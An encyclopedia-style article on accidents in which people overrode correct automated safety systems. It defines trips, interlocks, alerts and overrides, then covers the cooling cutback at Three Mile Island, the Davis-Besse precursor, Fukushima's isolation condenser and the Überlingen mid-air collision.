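# Disasters caused by operators overriding correct automated safety systems

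## What an automated safety system is and what counts as overriding it

An automated safety system is equipment or software that detects a dangerous condition and then acts, blocks an action or tells people what to do. Nuclear reactors, chemical plants, airliners, hospital drug pumps, cars and most kitchens have them. People can usually override such a system by cancelling what it has started, going against its instructions, clicking past its warnings or switching it off before the work begins. Some accidents happened, or grew worse, because people did this when the system was right.

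An *override* is a human decision to stop, contradict, disable or proceed past an automated safety system. Engineers in the process industries often use the term more narrowly. The Petro Solutions *Functional Safety Glossary*, which draws on an international standard, treats "override" as a synonym of "bypass", "defeat" and "inhibit", meaning an action or facility that keeps all or part of a safety function from running. Unlike that definition, the broader one includes a pilot who flies opposite to the equipment's instruction, even though the equipment works throughout.

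### Sensor, rule, output

The ground fault circuit interrupter, a kind of outlet or breaker common in American bathrooms, is one of the simplest automated safety systems. Current leaves the power source on one wire and returns on another. University of Rhode Island's *Devices for Household Electrical Safety* explains that the device measures both flows, and that if they differ, some of the current is taking an unintended path, possibly through a person. The device then shuts off the power. According to the Los Angeles Times (1998), a difference as small as 5 milliamps (five thousandths of an amp) can trigger it, and it responds in about a fortieth of a second. No person could react that fast. CPSC's *What Is a GFCI?*, a fact sheet from the American consumer safety agency, credits these devices with a key role in reducing electrocutions.

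Larger systems have the same parts. A sensor measures something, a decision rule compares the measurement with a threshold, and an output acts, blocks or advises. The industrial definition quoted in GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* lists sensors, logic solvers and final elements, where a final element is the valve or breaker that does the physical work. The current version of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), counts every device from the sensor to the final element as part of the system. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the British workplace safety regulator, also includes the electricity and compressed air on which the protection depends. Someone who cuts off the air supply to an emergency valve may therefore disable a safety system without touching anything called one.

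Designers of big systems duplicate parts so that one broken component doesn't decide whether the system acts. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes how this works in a family of American reactors. Each instrument feeds a switch that flips when the reading crosses a set value. The flipped switches actuate relays in two separate sets of logic, and each set checks whether enough relays have actuated. If so, it opens the breakers, and the control rods shut the reactor down. HSE mentions "two out of three" voting among sensors as one such arrangement, which keeps a single faulty sensor from causing or preventing a shutdown.

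An engineer also has to choose the threshold at which the system acts. A threshold too close to normal operating conditions causes unnecessary shutdowns, while one too far from them delays protection when the danger is real. HSE asks for adequate margins on both sides but leaves the engineer to decide how large they should be.

### Trips, interlocks, alerts and limits

A *trip* is an automatic shutdown that begins when a measured value crosses a limit. An everyday example is a bathroom outlet that shuts off and stays off until someone presses its reset button. HSE wants industrial trips to work the same way unless the designers can justify something else. A trip that reset itself could restart the equipment while the danger was still present.

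An *interlock* prevents an action until a safety condition is met. For example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open. Interlocks reset themselves, so the oven is ready again once the door is shut.

An *alert* is a warning that leaves the action to a person, as a smoke alarm does. The person is therefore part of the safety system, and engineers assign them a failure rate as they would any other part. For a well-designed system, HSE typically assumes that an operator will fail to take the correct action on 1 demand in 10. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may bring this down to 1 in 100. These figures are planning assumptions, not counts of real failures. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits the basic combination of alarm and operator with cutting risk by a factor of up to ten. So if a dangerous condition arises once a year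 and the only protection is an alarm and an operator, a planner should expect harm about once in ten years.

Some alerts include an instruction. The collision avoidance system on airliners, TCAS, issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend, and leaves the crew to fly the manoeuvre. German accident investigators, whose findings Flight International reported, described TCAS as "semi-automatic" and as a last line of defence. They wrote that TCAS is designed so that the only procedure after a resolution advisory is to follow it.

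Limits on what a user may enter or demand can be soft or hard. A user can override a *soft limit* after a warning. Many phones, for example, warn a listener who turns up the headphones past a certain volume, then let him confirm and continue. The user cannot override a *hard limit*. A rental scooter's motor stops pushing at the speed the company has chosen, whatever the rider does with the throttle. The company can still change that speed with new software, and a technician can often remove a limit that the person at the controls cannot.

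### Four forms of override

An override takes away protection that an automated safety system provides. Many human interventions don't do this. For example, an operator who shuts down a reactor by hand before the automatic trip adds protection. People override safety systems in four ways.

Operators may override a safety system by stopping a protective action already under way, such as by shutting off a pump the system has started or reopening a valve it has closed. American nuclear engineers recognized early that an interrupted protective action may do little good. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* called for a protective action, once started by hand, to go to completion. The 1971 engineering standard behind that guide, which the American nuclear regulator, the NRC (1999), later quoted, includes "initiation and completion" in its definition of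 a protective function. Neither document prevented operators from intervening afterwards. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators relied on the wrong gauge and cut emergency cooling.

Operators may override a system by going against its instruction, either by doing something else or by doing nothing when the instruction was to act. Over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002, an airliner's crew followed the air traffic controller's instruction instead of the collision alarm's.

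Operators may override a system by proceeding past a warning. An ordinary alert or soft limit indicates a danger without specifying what to do about it, and continuing may take a single click. Doctors and nurses routinely do this with medication alerts and with the dose limits on drug pumps. This category also includes people who have stopped reacting to alarms after many false ones.

Operators may also disable the protection beforehand, sometimes hours or years before the danger arises, and the person who disabled it may not be there when it does. Factory workers bypass interlocks to keep production going. At Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded during a test in 1986, operators could defeat some protections by connecting jumper wires to accessible terminals. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) adds that the plant's procedures permitted this in some circumstances. In Tempe, Arizona,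 in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after the company had switched off the car's factory-installed automatic braking and left a human as backup.

An override need not break any rule, as the Chernobyl procedures show. Forms of override also differ in the information available to the people present. Someone who stops a pump, defies an order or clicks past a warning can see the system's output and, at least in principle, weigh it. When a protection is already off, there may be no output to weigh. The people present are then not defying anything, and some of them may not know that the protection is missing.

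### When the system counts as correct

An automated safety system was correct in a given event if the harm would have been avoided or reduced had people left the system to act, or obeyed it, with everything else unchanged. An accident report that mentions both a disaster and a disabled protection does not by itself show that one led to the other.

Whether an override made a difference is a counterfactual question. It depends on what would have happened without the override, which no recording can show directly. Suppose a tenant takes the battery out of his smoke alarm and the flat burns down a week later. If he was asleep inside, the alarm would probably have woken him in time to get out or call for help. If the same fire broke out while the flat was empty and the neighbours were out of earshot, the missing battery made no difference.

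Experts can misjudge whether an automated safety system was correct. In 1986 the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group wrote that one blocked trip at Chernobyl "would have saved the reactor". In 1992 the group concluded that this claim no longer seemed valid, having learned that an emergency shutdown in a reactor of this design could initially increase the reaction. A safety system can detect the danger and act in time but still fail to help if its action is wrong for the state of the plant. Judging whether a system was correct therefore requires working out what would have happened after it acted.

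A system can pass the test without preventing all harm. Automatic braking passes, for example, if it turns a fatal collision into one that causes a broken leg. The test depends only on results, so a smoke alarm set off by shower steam counts as correct, by luck, if a fire happens to be smouldering upstairs. When a system gives an instruction, whether it passes also depends on what other people do, since an instruction to climb helps only if the other aircraft does not climb too.

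The test also doesn't determine whether the operator was to blame. An operator can override a correct system for reasons that seemed good given the evidence available at the time, or override a faulty one out of impatience and happen to be right.

A safety system can be correct on one occasion without being reliable. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* divides random component failures into safe ones, which may cause a spurious trip (a shutdown when there is no hazard), and dangerous ones, which may prevent the system from working when needed. Engineers usually express the reliability of a rarely needed protection as its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it will not work when a real hazard occurs. This measure excludes spurious trips, so a system can have a very low probability of failure on demand and still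 shut down the plant unnecessarily every other week.

If a gas detector shuts down a plant nineteen times in a year because of a bad sensor and a twentieth time because of gas, it is a correct system on the twentieth occasion by the test above, but an operator who saw the first nineteen shutdowns has little reason to think so. A trip that works on 99 of 100 real demands is much more reliable, but on the remaining demand it will fail an operator who trusts it.

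Inquiries examine overrides that ended badly, and with hindsight they can often establish that the system was correct. They seldom examine cases where an operator rightly cancelled a spurious trip. A collection of accidents can therefore show how people come to override correct systems, but not what share of overrides were mistakes.

### Why designers leave the override in

Although overriding a safety system can be dangerous, designers allow it partly because sensors fail and many of them measure a stand-in for the thing that matters. HSE gives the example of a gauge that infers the level of liquid in a tank from back pressure. A change in temperature alters the liquid's density and makes the reading wrong. Similarly, a sensor on the shaft of a chemical reactor's stirrer will show a normal speed even after the blades have fallen off, so HSE recommends measuring the torque. An operator with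 a second instrument, or a window, may have better information than the automatic system uses. But the operator's own gauges have the same weakness, and an operator who trusts a misleading gauge and overrides a correct safety system makes things worse.

Rules also get applied in situations that nobody foresaw. A driver stuck on a level crossing with the barriers down and a train coming should drive through the barrier, but a car that brakes automatically for obstacles would stop him if he could not override it. The designer who wrote the braking rule was thinking of walls and other cars. British law even requires an override in some workplaces. For sites with explosive atmospheres, *The Dangerous Substances and Explosive Atmospheres Regulations 2002* require that competent employees be able to manually shut down equipment and protective systems within automatic processes that deviate from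 their intended operating conditions. This applies only if providing or using the override "does not compromise safety". That condition is reasonable, but to apply it an employee has to answer the counterfactual question while the event is still going on, perhaps in seconds.

Maintenance is the most ordinary reason for switching off a safety system. A system that rarely has to act can have a dangerous failure that nobody notices, so staff test it to find such failures. HSE's rule of thumb for these systems is to test about ten times as often as one expects either a failure or a real demand. Tests and repairs may require taking part of the system out of service, so staff switch off some protection in order to keep it reliable. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, a design document for two planned reactors in Texas, gives operators manual switches to modify the trip logic for special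 operation, maintenance and testing. Certain bypasses need a key, and each of the four divisions of the protection system has its own key switches.

A bypass that makes sense during a repair becomes a hazard if it is still in place when the plant restarts. HSE therefore expects written procedures covering who may authorise an override, how the site secures and records it, who monitors and reviews it, and what must happen before the protection returns to service. It also expects controls to make sure that alarms operators have temporarily silenced become active again when they are needed.

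## Three Mile Island: operators trust the wrong gauge and cut emergency cooling

On 28 March 1979, operators at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania cut back an emergency cooling system a few minutes after it started automatically. The reactor's core overheated and suffered severe damage. After a six-month investigation, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that most of the radiation had stayed inside the plant and that the effects on physical health would be negligible. It estimated the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion, or more if the plant could not run again.

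### Pressurizer, relief valve and injection pumps

Pumps circulated water in a closed loop through the reactor, which heated it. In the steam generators, this hot water boiled a separate supply of water, and the steam drove the turbine. The water in the loop was far above its ordinary boiling point and stayed liquid only because it was kept at about 2,150 pounds per square inch (psi). If the pressure fell far enough, the water would boil, and steam cools fuel much less effectively than liquid water.

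The *pressurizer*, a tank connected to the loop, held water at the bottom and steam at the top and kept the pressure steady. Steam compresses far more easily than water, so it acted as a cushion when the water in the loop expanded or shrank. In normal operation this was the only steam in the loop, so operators could use the pressurizer's water level to judge how full the whole system was.

A *relief valve* on top of the pressurizer opened when the pressure rose too high. It let steam out through a drain pipe into a tank on the floor of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. The valve was supposed to close once the pressure dropped. If it stuck open, operators could close a second valve in the same line, the block valve.

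*High pressure injection* was part of the emergency cooling system. When the pressure in the loop fell to about 1,600 psi, a possible sign of a leak, two large pumps started automatically and forced in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. A reactor needs this water even after it has shut down. The nuclear reaction stops within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 percent as much as before the shutdown.

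### The first minutes

At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the steam generators began to stop, and the turbine shut down two seconds later. The steam generators then removed less heat from the reactor's cooling water, which grew hotter and expanded, raising the pressure. The relief valve opened within a few seconds. The reactor tripped about eight seconds after the first pump stopped, and every protection on the reactor itself had worked up to that point.

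The relief valve should have closed about 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel went off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The President's Commission found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. No instrument on the panel showed the valve's position.

Within the first minute, the water level in the pressurizer began to climb while the pressure continued to fall. At two minutes the pressure fell to 1,600 psi and high pressure injection came on. The NRC's *Reactor Scram Followed by a Safety Injection at Three Mile Island*, an early notice of the accident, records that all components of the emergency cooling system started and operated properly.

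The level kept rising. About two and a half minutes after injection began, operator Edward Frederick shut down one of the two pumps and throttled the other, leaving less than 100 gallons a minute going in. He later testified that the rapid rise had made him think injection was excessive and that "we were soon going to have a solid system". According to a preliminary chronology in the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, the second pump also stopped at about ten and a half minutes, and operators restarted a pump soon afterwards.

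About five and a half minutes into the accident, the water in the loop began to boil, and the level in the pressurizer rose further. The crew, now convinced that the system held too much water, began to drain some through another line. In the first 100 minutes, some 32,000 gallons, more than a third of the reactor cooling system's capacity, left through the stuck valve and this drain.

### Two hours of missed signs

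Other instruments indicated a leak. The drain pipe below the relief valve was hot, and one of the plant's emergency procedures gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But the valve, or one near it, had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, recalled seeing readings around 200°F on ordinary days. The recorded temperature reached 285°F that morning, but Zewe remembered a reading of about 230°F, which he attributed to heat left over from the valve's brief opening.

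In the first few minutes of the accident, the crew had to deal with more than 100 alarms and a separate fault that blocked the backup water supply to the steam generators for eight minutes. The fault took up the crew's attention but had no significant effect on the outcome. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump at the bottom of the containment building. Four minutes later a disc on the overfilled drain tank burst.

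Shortly after 5:00, the four large pumps that circulated water through the core started to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared that the shaking would break the pumps or their piping, so they shut down two of them at 5:14 and the other two 27 minutes later, as they had been trained to do. The NRC listed turning off the pumps among the causes of the fuel damage. Water can circulate through a reactor without pumps because hot water rises and cooler water sinks, but pockets of steam in the loop blocked this flow.

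By 6:15 the water had fallen below the top of the core. The operators closed the block valve at 6:22, which stopped the leak. They did not turn high pressure injection fully back on for almost another hour, and then ran it for only 18 minutes. By about 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been out of the water. The President's Commission estimated that the metal tubes around the fuel had failed in about 90 percent of the rods, and warned that nobody would know the full damage until the core was recovered and examined.

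### Why the level rose while the reactor lost water

The pressurizer gauge correctly showed a high water level in the pressurizer. The operators mistakenly treated that level as a measure of the water around the fuel.

The gauge would have been a reasonably good guide for the operators if the leak had been in a pipe low in the loop. In that kind of leak, the pressure and the pressurizer level both drop as water runs out, and the level recovers once injection has replaced the lost water. It is then sensible for an operator to wait for the level to recover before cutting injection.

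A leak at the top of the pressurizer, however, can raise the water level inside it. Steam escapes from the cushion, so less pressure holds down the water below, and water from the rest of the loop moves up into the tank. If the pressure falls far enough, water elsewhere in the loop boils. The steam takes up much more room than the water it came from and pushes the remaining liquid towards the opening. Something similar happens when a person opens a warm bottle of fizzy drink. Bubbles form throughout the bottle and push the drink up the neck and over the top, so anyone judging the contents by the level in the neck would think the bottle was full.

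At Three Mile Island the water level rose for several reasons in succession. At first the crew was pumping in more water than the valve was losing. Then the steam generators boiled dry, and the water in the loop heated up and expanded while injection added to the rise. Boiling in the loop was the last cause. Frederick cut the flow about a minute before the boiling began, when his interpretation of the gauge was more accurate than it was afterwards, and each further rise seemed to confirm it.

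The falling pressure contradicted this reading, because pressure should rise in a system that is filling with water. George Kunder, a technical superintendent who arrived at about 4:45, later testified that he had never seen the level so high while the pressure was low. The President's Commission noted that the control room showed the pressure and the temperature separately, and that no display showed directly that the combination meant the water was turning into steam.

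### The fear of "going solid"

A system is "solid" when water fills all of it, including the space at the top of the pressurizer that should hold steam. Without that steam cushion, a small change in temperature or the amount of water can cause a large change in pressure. Operators then have trouble controlling the pressure and may damage the equipment.

Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, trained operators not to let emergency injection fill the system. Mike Derivan, a shift supervisor at another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that a candidate who let this happen would fail the company's certification exam. He argues that the rule was right for leaks from the water-filled parts of the loop, but that the company had not worked out how the plant would behave with a leak from the steam space. The operators at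 Three Mile Island applied the rule as taught in a situation where it was wrong.

The President's Commission partly agreed with him. It called the training "greatly deficient" and said that the plant's procedures could be read in a way that led to the crew's actions. But it still described inappropriate operator action as the main factor that turned an incident into a serious accident.

### Whether injection would have saved the core

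The President's Commission found that without the throttling there would have been no core damage, even with the valve open.

The amounts of water make this plausible. The reactor lost 32,000 gallons in 100 minutes, an average of 320 gallons a minute, while the injection pumps could supply roughly 1,000 gallons a minute. The comparison is rough because full injection would have kept the pressure higher and driven water out of the valve faster, but some of the 32,000 gallons left through the drain that the operators had opened.

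People who disagree about who was to blame for Three Mile Island agree that the high pressure injection system responded correctly. The commission reported that other investigations had reached the same conclusion, and Derivan accepts it too, although he thinks the inquiries treated the operators unfairly. The finding is therefore firmer than the early claim about the blocked trip at Chernobyl, which the IAEA's advisers later withdrew.

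### The warning from Davis-Besse

Almost the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where Derivan worked. On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open. The cause was a relay missing from the valve's control circuit, according to an NRC record. The pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 psi in about 21 minutes, according to another.

Injection started, the pressurizer level rose, and the crew turned injection off. Derivan writes that five licensed operators took part in the decision or went along with it, and that all of them thought it was right. After about 20 minutes, the crew realized the valve was open, and they closed the block valve. The reactor was at only 9 percent power, so there was much less heat to remove than at Three Mile Island later, and no serious harm followed.

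Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox discussed the Davis-Besse event within weeks. An employee named Kelly raised the operators' handling of injection in a memo of 1 November 1977, asking for colleagues' thoughts and suggesting guidelines. A colleague named Walters answered nine days later that the crew had responded correctly given its training. As Derivan points out, Walters assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak, but at Davis-Besse they had moved in opposite directions.

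Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, gave a much blunter warning on 9 February 1978. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, Dunn (1978) wrote that the Davis-Besse crew had stopped injection because the pressurizer level was high, while the loop held a mixture of water and steam. The plant kept losing water for 20 to 30 minutes, until the level collapsed and the crew had to restart injection. At full power, with fuel that had been in use for longer, he thought it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered.

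Derivan's claim that the company did not understand this kind of leak is therefore too broad for the months just before the accident. Dunn understood that the gauge could read high while the system was losing water it needed. He proposed that operators stop high pressure injection only if the separate low pressure pumps had been delivering more water than the high pressure ones for ten minutes, or if the loop had returned to its normal pressure of about 2,200 psi with the temperature at or below normal. When Frederick cut the flow at Three Mile Island, the pressure was below 1,600 psi and the low pressure pumps had not taken over, so Dunn's rule would have required him to leave injection on.

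Neither the company nor the regulator passed such an instruction to the plants. The President's Commission found that an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, had also analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure more than a year before the accident, and had sent his analysis to both the company and the regulator. In January 1978, an NRC official had pointed out the mistake operators were likely to make. A relief valve also stuck at Three Mile Island's Unit 2 on 29 March 1978, because of a blown fuse and a faulty electrical module, according to an NRC record.

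The commission called the general problem a lack of "closure," meaning that people raised and studied safety issues but did not carry them through to a decision that reached those who needed it. Davis-Besse also shows how hard the mistake was to recognize. Derivan recalls that an NRC regional office objected to the plant's report on the event because the report did not call stopping injection an error. The person mainly responsible for writing it had been in the control room and still believed that the crew had acted correctly.

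### A rule for when to stop

In Bulletin 79-05A the NRC instructed plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors to make sure that operators "do not override automatic actions of engineered safety features". Once low pressure had started high pressure injection, it had to keep running until one of two conditions held:

- Both low pressure injection pumps were each delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute, and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes.
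- High pressure injection had run for 20 minutes, and the water in all the pipes leading out of and back into the reactor was at least 50°F below its boiling point at the current pressure.

Operators who stopped injection under the second condition had to restart it if they could not keep the 50-degree margin. The NRC also told plants to instruct operators not to rely on pressurizer level alone.

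A high level in the pressurizer may mean that the system is full, or that part of it is boiling and pushing water up into the pressurizer. Operators can distinguish the two by checking *subcooling*, the gap between the water's temperature and its boiling point. Water that is 50 degrees too cool to boil isn't producing steam, so if readings around the loop all show at least that margin, the operator has good reason to think that a high level means a full system.

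The rule's 20-minute wait would by itself have stopped Frederick from cutting injection when he did, since injection had been running for less than three minutes. The crew also could not have met the second condition at any time in the first hour. According to the NRC chronology, the pressure bottomed out at 1,350 psi at about six minutes, when the water leaving the reactor was at 584°F, about its boiling point at that pressure. The rule would have required a temperature of about 534°F or lower. The loop was still at its boiling point between 20 and 60 minutes.

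Operators still needed to know the boiling point, which changes with pressure. They could look it up in printed steam tables, but this was hardly practical with 100 alarms going off. On 17 April the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended a display that would continuously show operators how close the water was to boiling.

The flat ban on overriding lasted sixteen days. On 21 April the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05B* (1979) added an exception for cases where leaving a safety system on would make the plant unsafe. Its example was injection that threatened the reactor vessel, the steel container around the core. Cold steel is more brittle, so a cold vessel under high pressure may crack. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* applied the same rule and exception to Westinghouse reactors.

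The exception gave operators back some judgement, since the old worry about too much injection had a real basis. But the revised rule kept the 50-degree minimum and tied the upper limit to the vessel's pressure and temperature. Operators who wanted to stop injection to protect the vessel now had to justify it with those measurements, not just a high pressurizer level.

### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

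Operators at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan also stopped a cooling system that had started by itself. After the earthquake of 11 March 2011, the reactor at Unit 1 shut down and its *isolation condenser* came on. This system carries steam from the reactor through pipes in a large tank of water, where the steam condenses and flows back by gravity, so it needs no pumps. It cooled the reactor quickly, and about ten minutes later the operators closed its valves because their procedures limited cooling to 55°C an hour to protect the steel of the reactor vessel from the stress of a sudden temperature change. They then switched part of the system on and off by hand to stay within the limit.

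The tsunami arrived less than an hour after the earthquake and knocked out almost all electrical power, including the batteries for the controls and indicators. The condenser happened to be off when the power failed, and the core melted.

The override's effect on the outcome is much less clear than at Three Mile Island. The condenser's valves were designed to close when their control circuits lost power, as a precaution against leaks from a broken pipe. Even if the condenser had been running when the tsunami struck, it might therefore have shut off, although how far each valve would have closed depends on the order in which the different power supplies failed. Before the wave came, the operators also had no reason to think they would be unable to turn the condenser back on.

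At both Fukushima and Three Mile Island, operators put a rule meant to protect equipment ahead of a system meant to protect the core. The Fukushima crew read its instruments correctly and could have restarted the condenser at any time before the power failed. The Three Mile Island crew had working injection pumps all morning but left them throttled because it believed the reactor was full of water.

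## Überlingen: a crew obeys the controller instead of the collision alarm

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided at about 34,900 feet near Überlingen, a town on Lake Constance in southern Germany. All 71 people aboard died: 60 passengers and nine crew on the Tupolev, and the two pilots of the Boeing. Both aircraft had working TCAS collision alarms. Thirty-six seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's alarm issued an order to climb, just as an air traffic controller finished telling the crew to descend. The crew followed the controller's instruction. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who had misunderstood what was happening in their plant, this crew had to choose between two clear and opposite orders.

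### How TCAS works

Airliners carry a *transponder*, a radio that replies to queries with the aircraft's identity and altitude. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out each one's distance, direction and height from the replies, and how fast the gap is closing. It needs no ground equipment. TCAS can track aircraft up to 40 nautical miles ahead and about 9,000 feet above or below, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the final report on the collision by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency.

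TCAS then estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest to each other, updating it every second. If the predicted vertical gap at that point is too small, it warns the crew in two stages. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the American aviation regulator, gives the thresholds for flight above 20,000 feet. At 48 seconds the crew gets a *traffic advisory*, a voice announcing "traffic, traffic". At 35 seconds it gets a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb, climb".

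The thresholds are in seconds because the same distance leaves much less time when aircraft are closing quickly. The two aircraft at Überlingen were flying at right angles and closing at about 710 knots, or nearly 12 nautical miles a minute. They were 7.1 nautical miles apart when the resolution advisories came, so they had 36 seconds left.

After a traffic advisory, the crew should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but should not manoeuvre. The display isn't precise enough to manoeuvre by, and the other crew would not know what to expect. A resolution advisory is always vertical, and the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend. The logic avoids making the flight paths cross, so the higher aircraft normally goes up. At Überlingen the Boeing was lower by only about 50 feet, and its crew got the order to descend.

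The designers of TCAS assumed that a pilot would respond within five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. If the predicted gap stays too small, the unit can increase the instructed rate to 2,500 feet a minute or, in some circumstances, reverse the direction.

As a rough calculation, suppose each crew takes 5 of the 36 seconds to react, then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute (25 feet a second) for the remaining 31, covering about 775 feet. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends, they pass about 1,550 feet apart. If one follows its order and the other stays level, they pass about 775 feet apart. If both descend at the same rate, they stay at the same height. Real aircraft need time to build up vertical speed (the Boeing took about 12 seconds to reach 1,500 feet a minute), so the true separations would be somewhat smaller.

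### The last minute

The Tupolev, Bashkirian Airlines Flight 2937, was flying from Moscow to Barcelona. The commander was flying it from the left seat while an instructor supervised from the right. The instructor was the airline's chief pilot and, in the BFU's opinion, the pilot in command. A copilot with no official duties on this flight sat behind them. The Boeing, DHL Flight 611, was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both aircraft were level at 36,000 feet, and Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, was controlling them from Zurich.

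The Tupolev crew noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display more than two minutes before the collision, when it was about 27 nautical miles away to the left. At 21:34:36 (UTC) the commander said he had it in sight, and then that the display showed zero, meaning the two aircraft were at the same height. The Boeing's crew had probably not noticed the Tupolev. Its copilot had just handed over the controls to go to the lavatory at the back of the cockpit.

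At 21:34:42 both crews heard "traffic, traffic". Seven seconds later the controller told the Tupolev crew to descend to 35,000 feet and "expedite" because of crossing traffic. His message took almost eight seconds, and the instructor ordered the commander to descend before it ended. At 21:34:56, as the commander pushed the control column forward, the Tupolev's TCAS issued "climb, climb". The Boeing's TCAS issued "descend, descend", and its captain switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and began to descend.

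The Tupolev's copilot said of the alarm, "It says 'climb'." The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "Descend?" At 21:35:02 the commander pulled the column back, which stopped the descent from getting steeper. The BFU considered whether he was reacting late to the alarm or to the copilot, but concluded that he was adjusting a descent he had begun too sharply.

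The controller had received no reply to his first order, so at 21:35:03 he repeated it. This ended the discussion in the cockpit. The instructor acknowledged the order, the commander pushed the column forward again, and the aircraft was soon descending at more than 2,000 feet a minute. The controller also reported traffic at two o'clock at 36,000 feet, but the Boeing was at ten o'clock and had already dropped to about 35,600 feet. The instructor searched the sky ahead and to the right and saw no aircraft.

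At 21:35:19 the Boeing's pilots reported their "TCAS descent" to Zurich. The controller missed the report while an Airbus crew was calling him on another frequency. Five seconds later the Tupolev's TCAS issued "increase climb", and the copilot again remarked that the instruction was to climb. According to the BFU, he was apparently the only one who had judged the advisory correctly. At 21:35:32 the Boeing's tail fin struck the Tupolev, which broke up in the air. The Boeing lost most of the fin and crashed about 7 kilometres away.

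### Why the controller's order looked like the better one

After the traffic advisory, the crew expected to have to avoid the other aircraft, and seven seconds later the controller told them to descend. They had just begun descending when TCAS issued a command to climb. To follow it, they would have had to reverse the manoeuvre and disobey the person whose job was to keep the two aircraft apart. The controller had both aircraft on radar, and his second order seemed to confirm the first.

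The pilots could see the Boeing's lights, but with no moon and nothing else in view to help, they had no good way to judge its height or path for themselves.

The Tupolev crew's manual was also contradictory. It described keeping a visual lookout and following the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. Its table of responses listed "climb, climb" as a recommendation to the crew, but another page prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to an advisory. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with their clearance. Flight International therefore oversimplified when it reported that the guide, like the Tupolev manual and Russian regulations, gave controllers' instructions precedence over a resolution advisory.

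The word "backup" caused some of the confusion. According to the FAA, planners had used it for airborne collision avoidance since at least 1978, and an international circular repeated it in 1985. It could mean a system less important than the main one, or one that takes over when the main one has failed. At a US congressional hearing in 1992, a representative of the airline pilots' union argued for the second meaning. He wanted a system of last resort that pilots would obey "in a mandatory sense".

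The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, had not settled the matter either. One of its technical annexes stated that crews must avoid manoeuvring against an advisory. Its procedures for pilots, which crews were more likely to consult, let captains exercise "their best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict, but did not cover an advisory and a controller's order arriving together. A 1998 leaflet from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities did cover this case and recommended that pilots follow the advisory, but it had no legal force for either airline because neither airline's home country was a member.

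Training widened the difference between the crews. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course, but their airline had no simulator fitted with the system, and according to the airline they had never received a real advisory. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights. In the first half of 2002 the commander had made 12 foreign flights with the system and the instructor only four. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator, and their training programme was based on American guidance that the BFU called clear and unambiguous.

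### A controller working alone

The controller gave the Tupolev his first order to descend about a minute late. He needed to give it by 21:33:49 to keep the required 1,000 feet between the aircraft.

Two controllers had come on duty that evening, but one left to rest at about 21:15, as was usual when traffic was light. Management had tolerated this practice for years. The remaining controller's assistant was not qualified to control traffic. Meanwhile, technicians were changing how the computers divided up the airspace. They had switched his radar to a fallback mode, which removed the visual conflict alert that normally appears two minutes before two aircraft come too close. The BFU found that this alert would have let him separate the aircraft before TCAS became involved. A separate audible alert sounded at 21:35:00, four seconds after the resolution advisories, but nobody in the control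 room heard it.

A delayed Airbus heading for Friedrichshafen took up much of the controller's attention. He had to guide it from a second workstation, on a separate frequency, and arrange its arrival by telephone. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system, and the backup had a fault. He tried seven times to get through.

Controllers at Karlsruhe in Germany had a working conflict alert, which went off at 21:33:24. They tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. Their rules did not allow them to instruct aircraft in Zurich's airspace without coordinating with the Zurich controller. Zurich's main telephone system was available again at 21:34:37, but nobody had told the controller, and he did not answer the calls that then came through.

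### The German investigators' findings

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller did not notice in time that the aircraft were getting too close, and he gave his order too late to ensure the required separation. The Tupolev crew then followed his order and kept descending against the resolution advisory.

Investigators also identified systemic causes. The aviation authorities had not properly integrated TCAS into the rest of the aviation system, and the rules and instructions from ICAO, national regulators, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. Skyguide's management had not ensured that controllers staffed every open workstation at night, and had tolerated leaving one controller alone. FlightGlobal noted that the investigators criticised Skyguide more than the controller, whose competence they did not question.

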